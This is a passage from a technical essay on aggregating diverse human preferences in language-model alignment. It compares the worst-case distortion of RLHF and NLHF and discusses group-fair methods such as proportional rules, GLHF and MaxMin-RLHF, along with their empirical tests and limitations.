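Suppose choice probabilities rose linearly with the difference in utility, so that a person chose y over y' with probability 1/2 + k · (u(y) − u(y')). Averaging over people would give a win rate of 1/2 + k · (W(y) − W(y')), where W is average utility. The response with the highest average utility would win every comparison.

The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens as the difference grows, so many weak preferences move a win rate more than a few strong ones with the same total. At β = 10, ten people who each prefer y by 0.1 have more than four times the effect of one person who prefers y' by 1.

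Two populations can have the same win rate but differ in which response has the higher average utility. In the first, 31.6% of people value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 68.4% value x at 0 and y at 0.1. Nearly everyone in the smaller group chooses x, and 73% of the larger group chooses y, which gives a win rate of exactly one half. The average utility is 0.316 for x and 0.068 for y. The second population is the same with x and y exchanged, so its win rate is also one half, but y has the higher average utility by the same amount.

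A method that uses only the win rate cannot distinguish these populations, however many comparisons it has. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs exist for any nonlinear choice curve. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for training, showing that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average reward across users.

### The smallest loss that any rule can guarantee

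A method may still do reasonably well without knowing the averages. Gölz and colleagues measure how much it can lose by its distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get, on average, only a fifth of the utility that was possible.

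Choosing x and y equally often in the example above gives an average of 0.192, so the ratio is 1.6. More responses make the problem harder. Suppose there are 100, of which one is like x in the first population and the other 99 are like y. Annotators split evenly on every pair, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which response is like x. Under any rule the developer uses, at least one response is picked at most 1% of the time, and that response could be the one like x. If it is, average utility is about 0.071, compared with a possible 0.316, a ratio of 4.5.

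As the number of responses grows and the weak preferences become weaker, the ratio approaches

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

No rule that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller loss. For large β this limit is close to β/2, which Gölz and colleagues write as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the limit still holds if developers choose each pair based on earlier answers.

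### Why the equilibrium policy reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy towards the equilibrium of the preference game, never loses more than this factor. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines, which make averages easy to handle.

Let s = σ(β) − 1/2. For a difference d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βd) − 1/2 lies below its tangent at zero, which is βd/4. It lies above the chord that joins its two ends, which is s · d. It follows that for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

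σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u − s · v.

If u is at least v, the tangent shows that the left side is at most (β/4)(u − v). Since s is at most β/4, replacing β/4 with s in front of v cannot lower this bound. If u is smaller than v, the chord shows that the left side is at most s(u − v), and replacing s with β/4 in front of u cannot lower that bound.

Now let u be a person's utility for a response from the equilibrium policy π, and v the same person's utility for a response from π*, the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses gives

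P(π ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · W(π) − s · W(π*).

No rival beats π on average, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore

W(π*) / W(π) ≤ (β/4) / s = (β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

The proof needs only the fact that π does not lose to π*, so it also works when a limit on KL divergence keeps both policies near a reference policy. It extends to the KL penalty that developers normally use. If another policy is at least as close to the reference as the regularised equilibrium policy, its penalty is no larger, so beating the equilibrium policy would give it a higher penalised payoff, which the equilibrium rules out. The regularised policy therefore has the same guarantee against every such policy.

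This standard becomes lenient when the penalty is heavy. A policy identical to the reference would meet it perfectly, because no other policy is as close to the reference.

### Bounds for reward-based methods

Without a KL limit, the best policy for a fitted reward model always produces the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues bound this policy's loss by applying the linear inequality twice, once for the Borda winner and once for the response with the highest average utility, which squares the factor. They also construct populations in which the loss is at least (1 − o(1))β, about twice the equilibrium policy's worst case when β is large. The reward-based policy's worst case lies between these bounds.

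| β | Equilibrium policy, worst case | Reward-based policy, at least | Reward-based policy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 |

DPO has the same bounds, because with unlimited data it reaches the same policies as RLHF.

The population below, adapted from their construction, shows how a reward model can go wrong at β = 10.

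| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 18% | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| **Average** | 0.313 | 0.190 | 0.049 |

Response a wins 50.4% of comparisons with b and 59.3% with c, so the equilibrium policy always produces a, the best response on average. But if 90% of the sampled responses are b and the rest are split evenly between a and c, the Borda scores depend almost entirely on results against b, where c wins 52.3%. Response c then gets the highest score, 0.516 against 0.508 for a, so the reward-based policy produces c and delivers less than a sixth of the highest possible average utility.

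### Starting models and sampled pairs

Gölz and colleagues prove that adding a KL limit can make the worst-case distortion of reward-based methods grow exponentially in β, while the bound for the equilibrium policy stays the same.

Their proof uses a population in which almost everyone values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. A tiny minority values b at 1 and everything else at 0. With β = 10, the minority is about one person in 2,200. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins 0.050% of these comparisons and a only 0.035%, because the minority's strong preference for b outweighs everyone else's slight preference for a over b. If almost all the data are comparisons with c, the reward model scores b above a, even though a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b.

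This would do no harm if the policy could always produce c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b half the time each, and c so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can produce it noticeably often. The reward-based policy then moves to b, while the equilibrium policy moves to a, which has about 220 times the average utility of b.

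The example depends on an extreme mismatch, since c appears in most of the comparisons but the starting model almost never writes it. If the comparisons came from the starting model, most would be between a and b, and the reward model would rank a higher. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the distribution of compared responses matches that of the starting model.

One of them, Nika Haghtalab, has since written a partial defence of RLHF with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* responds to the exponential result with a finer analysis of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. The analysis centres on the mismatch between the sampled responses and the starting model's own. The exponential bound is therefore better read as a warning about training on responses that the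 model would rarely write than as a prediction for RLHF in general.

The results so far assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some responses appear mainly against particular rivals, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit at any fixed β, while NLHF keeps its bound. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and these comparisons determine the models' Bradley–Terry scores and ranks. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. In principle, its top model could be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, but the theorem does not show that this has happened.

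### When the reward-based policy does better

A smaller worst-case loss does not make the equilibrium policy better for every population. The two-group population described earlier is an example. In it, 60% of annotators value responses a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Response b is better on average, with a utility of 0.94 compared with 0.60 for a. Annotators now choose with some noise, and developers sample the three responses equally often.

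| β | Share choosing a over b | Equilibrium policy | Average utility | Reward-based policy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | b | 0.94 | b | 0.94 |
| 5 | 38% | b | 0.94 | b | 0.94 |
| 10 | 44% | b | 0.94 | b | 0.94 |
| 20 | 53% | a | 0.60 | b | 0.94 |
| No noise | 60% | a | 0.60 | b | 0.94 |

At β = 10, members of the majority prefer a so slightly that they choose b 27% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses b. Response b therefore wins 56% of comparisons, and the equilibrium policy always produces it. As β rises, the majority chooses a more consistently. Above about β = 16, a wins most comparisons and the equilibrium policy switches to it, with a loss factor of 1.57. The reward-based policy still produces b because b does much better than a against c.

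The comparison reverses in the version where the majority values b at only 0.1 and a is better on average. At β = 10, the equilibrium policy produces a, but the reward-based policy still produces b. Without noise, the two versions are indistinguishable to both methods, so the equilibrium policy is right in one and the reward-based policy in the other.

The worst-case factor also overstates the possible loss for populations like the first version, in which one response nearly satisfies everyone. Brodkey and colleagues derive a sharper bound by applying the linear inequality to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite. The equilibrium policy's average shortfall is at most the same factor times the smallest average shortfall that any single policy can achieve. Always producing b leaves an average shortfall of 0.06. At β = 20 the factor is 10, so the equilibrium policy's average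 shortfall is at most 0.60, which guarantees an average utility of at least 0.40. The ordinary bound guarantees only 0.094, and the actual average utility is 0.60.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The worst-case factor depends on β, which nobody observes directly. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a factor of 2.34 for NLHF, which they consider quite reasonable. The factor grows without limit as choices become perfectly reliable. In the older theory of voting without noise, even randomised rules can lose a factor that grows with the square root of the number of options, which would be a useless guarantee for a language model. Noise in people's choices makes it possible to have a bound that doesn't depend on the number of responses.

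The noise in an annotator's choices may be a poor guide to how much they care. An annotator might care very little about British spelling and still choose it every time, and a model that infers intensity from noise would treat this as a strong preference. Another might click the wrong button on a very important question. Disagreement between annotators is also ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether it reflects lasting differences between people, answers that a forced choice between two options hides, or both.

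The assumption that everyone has the same β also matters. We cannot tell from comparisons whether a person answers inconsistently because they are careless or because they care little about the difference, so people who answer more consistently gain influence. For example, suppose that in the first version of the two-group population, the minority answers with β = 10 and the majority with β = 20. Response a then wins 53% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy switches to it, although nobody's utilities have changed.

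The proof still holds if β varies between people, but the bound is weaker. The tangent then uses the largest β and the chord uses the smallest. If the values range from 1 to 10, the factor is 10.8 instead of 5.0.

Distortion also requires a meaningful zero. Suppose we change every utility u in the two-group population to 0.5 + u/2 and double β from 20 to 40. All choice probabilities stay the same, but the average utilities of b and a become 0.97 and 0.80, so the loss factor falls from 1.57 to 1.21, while the worst-case bound doubles from 10 to 20. The comparisons can't show which scale is right. The bound on shortfalls avoids this problem because it measures each person's loss relative to their own favourite, but it still requires a common unit for comparing losses between people.

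The NLHF guarantee also requires a lot of data. With one comparison per person, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, but grows in inverse proportion to how often the rarest response appears in the sample. A language model can write so many different responses that most would never appear. The theorem treats each prompt separately and does not cover a preference model's predictions about responses that no annotator has seen.

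### What richer questions would reveal

Gölz and colleagues ask whether a little extra information could overcome their lower bound. Other researchers have shown that it can, if preferences have enough structure.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each response by numerical features and each person by a vector of weights on those features. They assume that every weight vector has length 1, that people answer without error, and that developers can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

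To see why, suppose a developer chooses the difference in features, q, at random for each person. The developer records q if the person prefers the first response and −q if they prefer the second. Over many questions, one person's records would average to a multiple of that person's weights, and the multiple is the same for everyone because all the weight vectors have the same length. Averaging one record from each of many people therefore reveals the average weights, and so the average utility of every response. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal length, which excludes a minority that cares ten times as much as everyone else.

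One comparison still cannot show how unequally people fare. Suppose half of one population wants long answers and half wants short ones, while half of another population wants warm answers and half wants cold ones. Any question about length and warmth splits both populations evenly. But a long answer pleases half of the first population and annoys the rest, while the second population doesn't care about length.

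Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. The developer can ask everyone to choose between a long and a short answer twice, making the long one slightly warmer the first time and slightly colder the second. People in the first population choose the same length both times, while people in the second switch. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights in their model. One graded comparison per person, in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, is also enough. Once developers know the distribution, they could penalise inequality or choose a set of responses that serves different people.

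Without this structure, two answers may not be enough. Take the two populations at the start of this section, in which 31.6% of people strongly prefer one response and the rest slightly prefer the other. If each person compares x and y twice, with independent noise, 37% of people in both populations choose x twice and 37% choose y twice. With three comparisons, 33% of people choose x every time in the population where x is better, compared with 27% in the other. Real people would probably remember their earlier answers, so the questions would have to differ in wording.

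Other kinds of question can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies whether people who value one response highly also tend to value another. Pairwise comparisons cannot identify these correlations, but the paper proves that asking people to pick the best of three responses can. Halpern and colleagues add that the time a person takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

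Some developers already collect part of this information. For example, contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT, and a ranking of four responses contains a best-of-three choice for each of its four triples. Splitting the rankings into anonymous pairs removes the record of which answers came from the same person. Developers could keep that record by storing an annotator number with each label.

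## Methods that give guarantees to groups

If developers record which annotator gave each label, they can measure how well a trained policy serves each group. Some methods use these records during training, either to give groups different responses or to find a single policy that protects the worst-off group. Others use anonymous comparisons and aim to give each group a share of responses proportional to its size.

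### Proportional shares from anonymous comparisons

Anonymous comparisons put an upper limit on the share of annotators who rank each response first, though they do not always determine the exact share. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each of its rivals, so their share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate. In the three-group population, a wins 65% of comparisons with b and 45% with c, so at most 45% of annotators can rank a first. The limits for b and c are 35% and 20%.

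Kim and colleagues turn these limits into a policy. If u(y) is the lowest win rate of y against any other response, the policy produces y with probability

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

In the three-group population, the limits add up to 1. The true shares also add up to 1 and none can exceed its limit, so each share must equal its limit. The policy therefore produces a 45% of the time, b 35% and c 20%, which matches the group sizes. In the two-group population, it produces a 60% of the time, b 40%, and never c.

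The limits often add up to more than 1, and the shares are then uncertain. Kim and colleagues give an example of two populations that produce the same comparisons. In the first, a third of people rank the responses a, b, c; a third b, a, c; and a third c, a, b. In the second, two thirds rank them a, b, c and one third c, b, a. In both populations, the limits are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c. The policy therefore produces a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each, even though a third of the first population ranks b first and nobody in the second does.

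Each response's probability is at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits. In the example, the sum is 4/3, so every group gets at least 75% of its proportional share. Developers can calculate this minimum without knowing the true shares. In the earlier population with a fourth response, d, which 30% of people rank first and 70% rank last, the sum is 1.3. The policy produces d about 23% of the time, whereas the maximal lottery never does.

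The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. If every comparison splits evenly, a method has no basis for favouring any response, yet half the population might rank the same one first while the other half ranks it last. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee more than 2/n of a proportional share, where n is the number of responses. With 100 responses, that is 2%. Typical cases may be better, since the limits guaranteed about 34% on average in simulated populations with 20 responses.

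### What the proportional rule gains and gives up

The rule also satisfies monotonicity, which means a response never becomes less likely when people rank it higher. Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, as the earlier variant of the three-group population showed. Under the proportional rule, the same gain in support for a over b raises the probability of a from 41% to 45%.

Lying helps a group less than it does under the other methods. If a share w of the population ranks y first, that group cannot raise the probability of y above u(y) / (u(y) + 1 − w) by misreporting its preferences. In both running examples, this bound equals w, so no group can make its favourite more likely by lying. With a reward model, a small group can switch the policy completely by lying. The bound is looser when the comparisons leave the shares uncertain, and in the worst case it is (1 + w)/2, or 60% for a group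 of 20%.

No method can both be proportional and always produce a Condorcet winner. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues multiply each u(y) by exp(λ · u(y)) before rescaling. In the two-group population, a's probability is 60% at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 1 and 92% at λ = 10. As λ grows, the policy's probability concentrates on the response with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

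The rule ignores second choices and strength of preference. In the two-group population, it produces b 40% of the time whether the majority values b at 0.9 or 0.1. When the majority values b at 0.9, the rule's average utility is 0.74, compared with 0.94 for always producing b. When the majority values b at 0.1, the rule's average utility is 0.54, compared with 0.60 for always producing a.

Reworded copies are a more serious problem for language models. Suppose the three-group population judges ten wordings of b and splits evenly between any two of them. Each wording has a limit of 0.35, so together they get 84% of the responses, while a gets 11%. A developer using the proportional rule would therefore need to group responses by meaning first.

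### Tests of the proportional rule

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. In each of 50 trials, they drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings and trained three kinds of policy. The reward-based policy and the equilibrium policy won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a policy that chose films at random, but both gave the supporters of at least one film nothing. The proportional policy won 60%, but the worst-represented film got 49% of its proportional share on average. The average limit was 0.19, nearly four times the average true share of 0.05, so the limits alone would have guaranteed only about 26%.

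The other tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and simulated groups. In training, the model first learned to identify the toughest rival for each response, which gives an estimate of u(y), and then learned to match the resulting proportions. For questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators, the worst-represented colour got about 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under DPO.

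For a larger set of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote responses for two invented groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. With only two kinds of response, the formula should recover these shares exactly. When the groups differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got only 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. When they differed in preferred style, it got 50%, compared with 38% under DPO. Kim and colleagues point to noise from GPT-4.1, which also sorted the trained model's answers by group. Still, the results show that a formula can be exact on a preference table but may work poorly after approximate training.

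### Different responses for different groups

Developers who know a user's group don't have to give everyone the same policy. In the two-group population, they could give a to the 60% and b to the 40%, so that everyone gets their first choice. If groups do not overlap, developers can run a separate preference game for each.

Most people belong to several groups, but each person can receive only one response at a time. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would spread the data too thinly, since 20 groups can form more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which keeps one policy and one weight for each group. They call these group policies specialists. The algorithm works on a fixed prompt with a list of possible responses, and each person in training makes one comparison:

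1. Look up the person's groups and mix the specialists for those groups according to their weights.
2. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the person to choose.
3. Shift those specialists towards the winner and away from the loser, while keeping each one within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy.
4. Increase the weight of each specialist that favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did, and reduce the weight of each one that favoured it less.

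A less expected win earns a higher score. Suppose the mixture produces a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%. If a beats b, a's score is 0.375 and b's is −0.625. If b wins instead, b's score is 0.625 and a's is −0.375. These scores always average to zero under the mixture, so a specialist gets a positive average score only by doing better than the mixture.

The final policy is the average of the mixtures from all rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick a round at random and use that round's mixture for the user's groups. It therefore has to know users' groups during both training and deployment.

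### The guarantee and its dependence on group size

GLHF's guarantee covers every named group at once. Let T be the number of people in training and p a group's share of the population. With high probability, no fixed policy has an average margin over GLHF's policy in that group of more than

8 · √(RH / (Tp)) + 8 · RH / (Tp).

A fixed policy here gives everyone the same distribution over responses. R is the number of responses minus one. H grows with the allowed KL distance, the required confidence and the logarithm of the number of groups.

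Tp is the expected number of people from the group, so the same guarantee for a group one tenth the size needs ten times as many people in total. With six groups, four responses, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it takes about 1.9 million people to guarantee a margin of at most 0.1 for a group that makes up 10% of the population. The number of groups has a much smaller effect, since going from 6 to 600 roughly doubles the number of people required.

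If choices follow the logistic model from the previous section, the guarantee also limits each group's loss of average utility. With enough data, every group has the same worst-case factor as the whole population has under NLHF. No method can improve on this factor if group membership is unrelated to preferences. The possible loss shrinks as a group's members agree more, and it approaches zero if they share a favourite that the KL limit allows the policy to produce every time.

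The guarantee still follows majority preference within each group. If a developer treated the whole two-group population as one named group and set no KL limit, GLHF would move towards always producing a. The 40% would benefit only if the developer named a group that separated them from the majority.

### Coffee ratings and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They set aside some respondents to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the tests. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers simulated comparisons by taking two coffees for each person in the training data and recording the one that person rated higher as the winner.

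A second study used only simulated participants. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen characters with different ages, education, technical backgrounds and tastes in writing. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 simulated participants.

Each group's distortion was measured relative to its own best fixed policy, using ratings held out from training. The table gives the average distortion for the worst group, where 1 means no loss.

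| Method | Coffee, real ratings | Sky answers, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF did much worse with only one group, so most of its advantage over NLHF comes from using group membership. But in the coffee study, the uniform policy, which chooses a coffee at random, also beat NLHF for the worst-off group. Training on the whole population raised average utility but made several groups worse off. The uniform policy did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

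GLHF kept its advantage over NLHF when the researchers added noise to the choices. With β = 4, the worst-group figures for the coffee study were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. At the highest noise levels, though, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained policy.

These results do not follow from the theoretical guarantee. With about 3,000 people in training and 95% confidence, the formula allows a margin of about 0.85 even for the group that contains everyone. For a group of 10%, the margin is more than 1, which is too wide to rule out any result. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment and had already seen the data. Both studies also used a short fixed list of options, so neither trained a language model to write responses.

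### Putting the worst-off group first

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a single policy for everyone. It fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

min_g E[r_g(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_g is the reward model for group g. The minimum selects the group with the lowest expected reward, so training improves the policy for whichever group is currently worst off.

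This objective does not depend on group size. With the first set of utilities for the two-group population and no penalty, the best policy produces b about 91% of the time, and that policy would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population instead of 40%. This protects small groups strongly, but a tiny group with unusual demands could also determine most of the responses that everyone else gets.

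The objective also compares rewards between groups. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot justify this, because they determine only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 0.5 to all three of the minority's utilities would reduce b's share in the best policy from 91% to 45%. Developers therefore have to decide when groups count as equally well off, for example by giving each group's favourite response the same reward.

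Group size still matters in practice because a small group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an early MaxMin experiment in which a model wrote film reviews. In the simulation, the majority of annotators preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. The policy served the minority less well as its share of the annotators shrank, and the two groups fared similarly only when that share was at least about 20%. The cause was probably a poor reward model for the minority. If the minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its model has only 100 examples to learn from.

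Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups' reward models share most of their parameters. A shared layer represents each response by a few traits, such as correctness or brevity, and each group has its own weights for these traits. All annotators' comparisons help to train the shared layer, so the minority group's comparisons are needed mainly to determine that group's weights. They prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of each group, though some dependence on group size must remain, since developers could not learn the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons.

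They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems, again with simulated groups. In the first task, everyone valued short reviews, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the second, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
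|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A MaxMin policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods fell well short of what was possible. Sharing parameters helped at every minority share on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only up to 10% and did worse than MaxMin at 15% and 20%. A group with enough data of its own may lose accuracy when its reward model has to fit into a few shared traits. The mathematics scores vary irregularly, with MaxMin doing worse at 5% than at 1%, so I would be wary of inferring a precise threshold from them.

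### Changing the order of play

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the simultaneous preference game with a sequential one. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it before giving its own. The Leader's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response to the Follower's. Randomising no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower reacts to the actual response.

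Without KL penalties, the Follower chooses the response that does best against the Leader's. The Leader therefore chooses the response with the highest u(y), the same quantity that Kim and colleagues use as a limit on group size. In the three-group population, the Leader gives a and the Follower answers with c, which beats a by 55% to 45%. If the Follower then improves on its own answer, it gives b and then a again, so a user who sees three responses in a row sees every group's favourite.

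The paper presents this as a way to fit a response to an individual after training on pooled preferences. It works only when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the two-group population, the Leader gives a and the Follower can do no better than repeat it, so the minority never sees b, however many revisions it asks for. A KL penalty would add some variety, but it would not be very useful. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a uniform reference, the Follower would respond to a with b 21% of the time and with c just as often, even though everyone prefers b to c.

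In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat policies trained with RLHF and NLHF, while the Leader performed about as well as the NLHF policy. The Follower has the advantage of seeing a draft before it answers. It also improved responses from other models without further training. The five attributes in the paper's experiment with Nash-MD were qualities of a response, so the experiment does not show how well the Follower serves separate groups of people.

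Developers could also change the game to guard against shifts in the mix of users. Suppose the larger group in the two-group population might make up 40% to 60% of future users. A policy that always produces a could then win as few as 40% of comparisons with b. One that produces a and b equally often would win at least 45% against any rival, for any mix in that range. Finding this policy requires a separate preference table for each group, so the training data must include group labels.

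### Several reward models instead of one

A set of reward models can represent a majority cycle, which a single reward model cannot. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira in 2025, that fits such a set without using annotators' identities. The set should be calibrated to the pairwise preferences, meaning that for each pair of responses, the proportion of reward models that score one response higher matches the proportion of annotators who prefer it.

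Five reward models are enough for the two-group population. Three rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so 60% rank a above b and all five rank b above c. The three-group population requires twenty, with nine, seven and four models for its three rankings. In both cases, the models' shares of first choices match the population's.

Other data can fit several sets of reward models. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, a set of three reward models with three different favourite responses fits the same comparisons as a set with only two. The collection also doesn't determine which response a user should get. Developers could pick one of the reward models at random for each conversation, which would give roughly proportional results, or show users each model's favourite response and let them choose.

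### Comparing the methods

The methods require different information and offer different kinds of protection, as the table shows. All the guarantees assume accurate estimates, and all except those for GLHF and MaxMin also assume no KL penalty.

| Method | Group labels | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | None | One policy | Every group gets at least a known fraction of its proportional share |
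| GLHF | In training and at deployment | Different policies for different combinations of groups | No fixed policy is much more popular in any named group |
| MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF | In training | One policy | The worst-off group's reward is as high as possible |
| Stackelberg learning | None | A first response and revisions | The first response has the smallest possible worst defeat |
| Calibrated reward models | None | Several reward models | The models disagree on each pair in the same proportions as annotators |

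GLHF offers the most to users who can say what they want, since it can give different people different responses. A single policy makes more sense when everyone has to share one answer, as with a public notice. The proportional rule may be the easiest to try on an existing dataset if there are only a few kinds of response. MaxMin suits cases in which one group, such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, could suffer serious harm, provided developers can measure that harm on a common scale.

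The evidence from real people is limited to film rankings and coffee ratings. Both studies generated comparisons from these data instead of asking people to compare responses from a language model. Researchers who trained language models to serve different groups, as with the proportional rule and SharedRep-RLHF, simulated the groups. A stronger test would be to recruit people from several groups, train language models on their comparisons, and ask other members of the same groups to judge the models' responses.

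### Who defines the groups?

A guarantee for named groups can fail to protect people in unnamed groups. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of young women, young men, older women and older men. Young women and older men prefer x, while young men and older women prefer y. If the named groups are women, men, young people and older people, every group splits evenly between x and y. A policy that always produces x then meets GLHF's guarantee perfectly, although half the population never gets the response it wants.

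A developer could solve this by naming the four combinations as groups, but would first have to suspect that the combinations matter. Each combination is also smaller than the original groups, so its guarantee is weaker. Brodkey and colleagues cite earlier work on fairness that made the same point about broad demographic categories, which can hide large errors for the smaller groups within them.

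Methods that need no labels avoid this choice but involve others. The proportional rule defines a group as the people who share a favourite response, so the groups change with the prompt and the responses listed. The rule cannot identify a persistent minority that loses on many prompts. It gives such a minority some of the responses on each prompt, but developers could not check how its members fare overall without knowing who they are.

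### Privacy and misclassification

GLHF needs to know which groups a user belongs to before it can answer. Brodkey and colleagues point out that AI assistants with user accounts already have relevant information, such as custom instructions, settings and saved memories. People who told an assistant about their children to get help with a school form may not expect it to use that fact when answering other questions. Membership of some groups, such as those based on religion or health, is even more sensitive.

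MaxMin-RLHF has an advantage here because it needs group labels only for annotators, and developers can ask annotators for consent. Mukherjee and colleagues note that developers can also infer the groups by clustering annotators, which avoids asking about demographics but makes it harder to say whom the policy protects.

Group averages can also misrepresent individuals. A coffee expert who likes a coffee that most experts dislike may get a worse recommendation because they are labelled an expert. Grouping users by what they say they want, such as short answers or technical detail, reduces this problem and reveals less about them. It is also more likely to group people with similar preferences, which is when GLHF's guarantee is strongest.

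### Entrenching existing views

A system that gives each group the answers it prefers may reinforce what people already believe. GLHF does not distinguish between a preference for short answers and a preference for answers that support a mistaken belief. In the study about the colour of the sky, the simulated readers rarely liked a false answer best. But if a group did prefer one, training would make that answer more common for its members.

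The KL limit offers only partial protection. With four responses, a uniform reference and the limit of 0.5 from the coffee study, a policy can still produce one response about 73% of the time. A developer could remove false or dangerous answers from the list before training, but this would override some groups' preferences and need a separate justification.

A proportional policy has nearly the opposite effect. In the two-group population, the 40% minority sees the majority's favourite in 60% of responses, and the majority sees b in 40%. This could be valuable for a political question, where people may benefit from arguments they would not have chosen. For a question about formatting, it would only give many users a result they like less. The experiments on films, coffee and simulated readers measured preferences at one point in time, so they cannot show whether either approach changes people's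 views.
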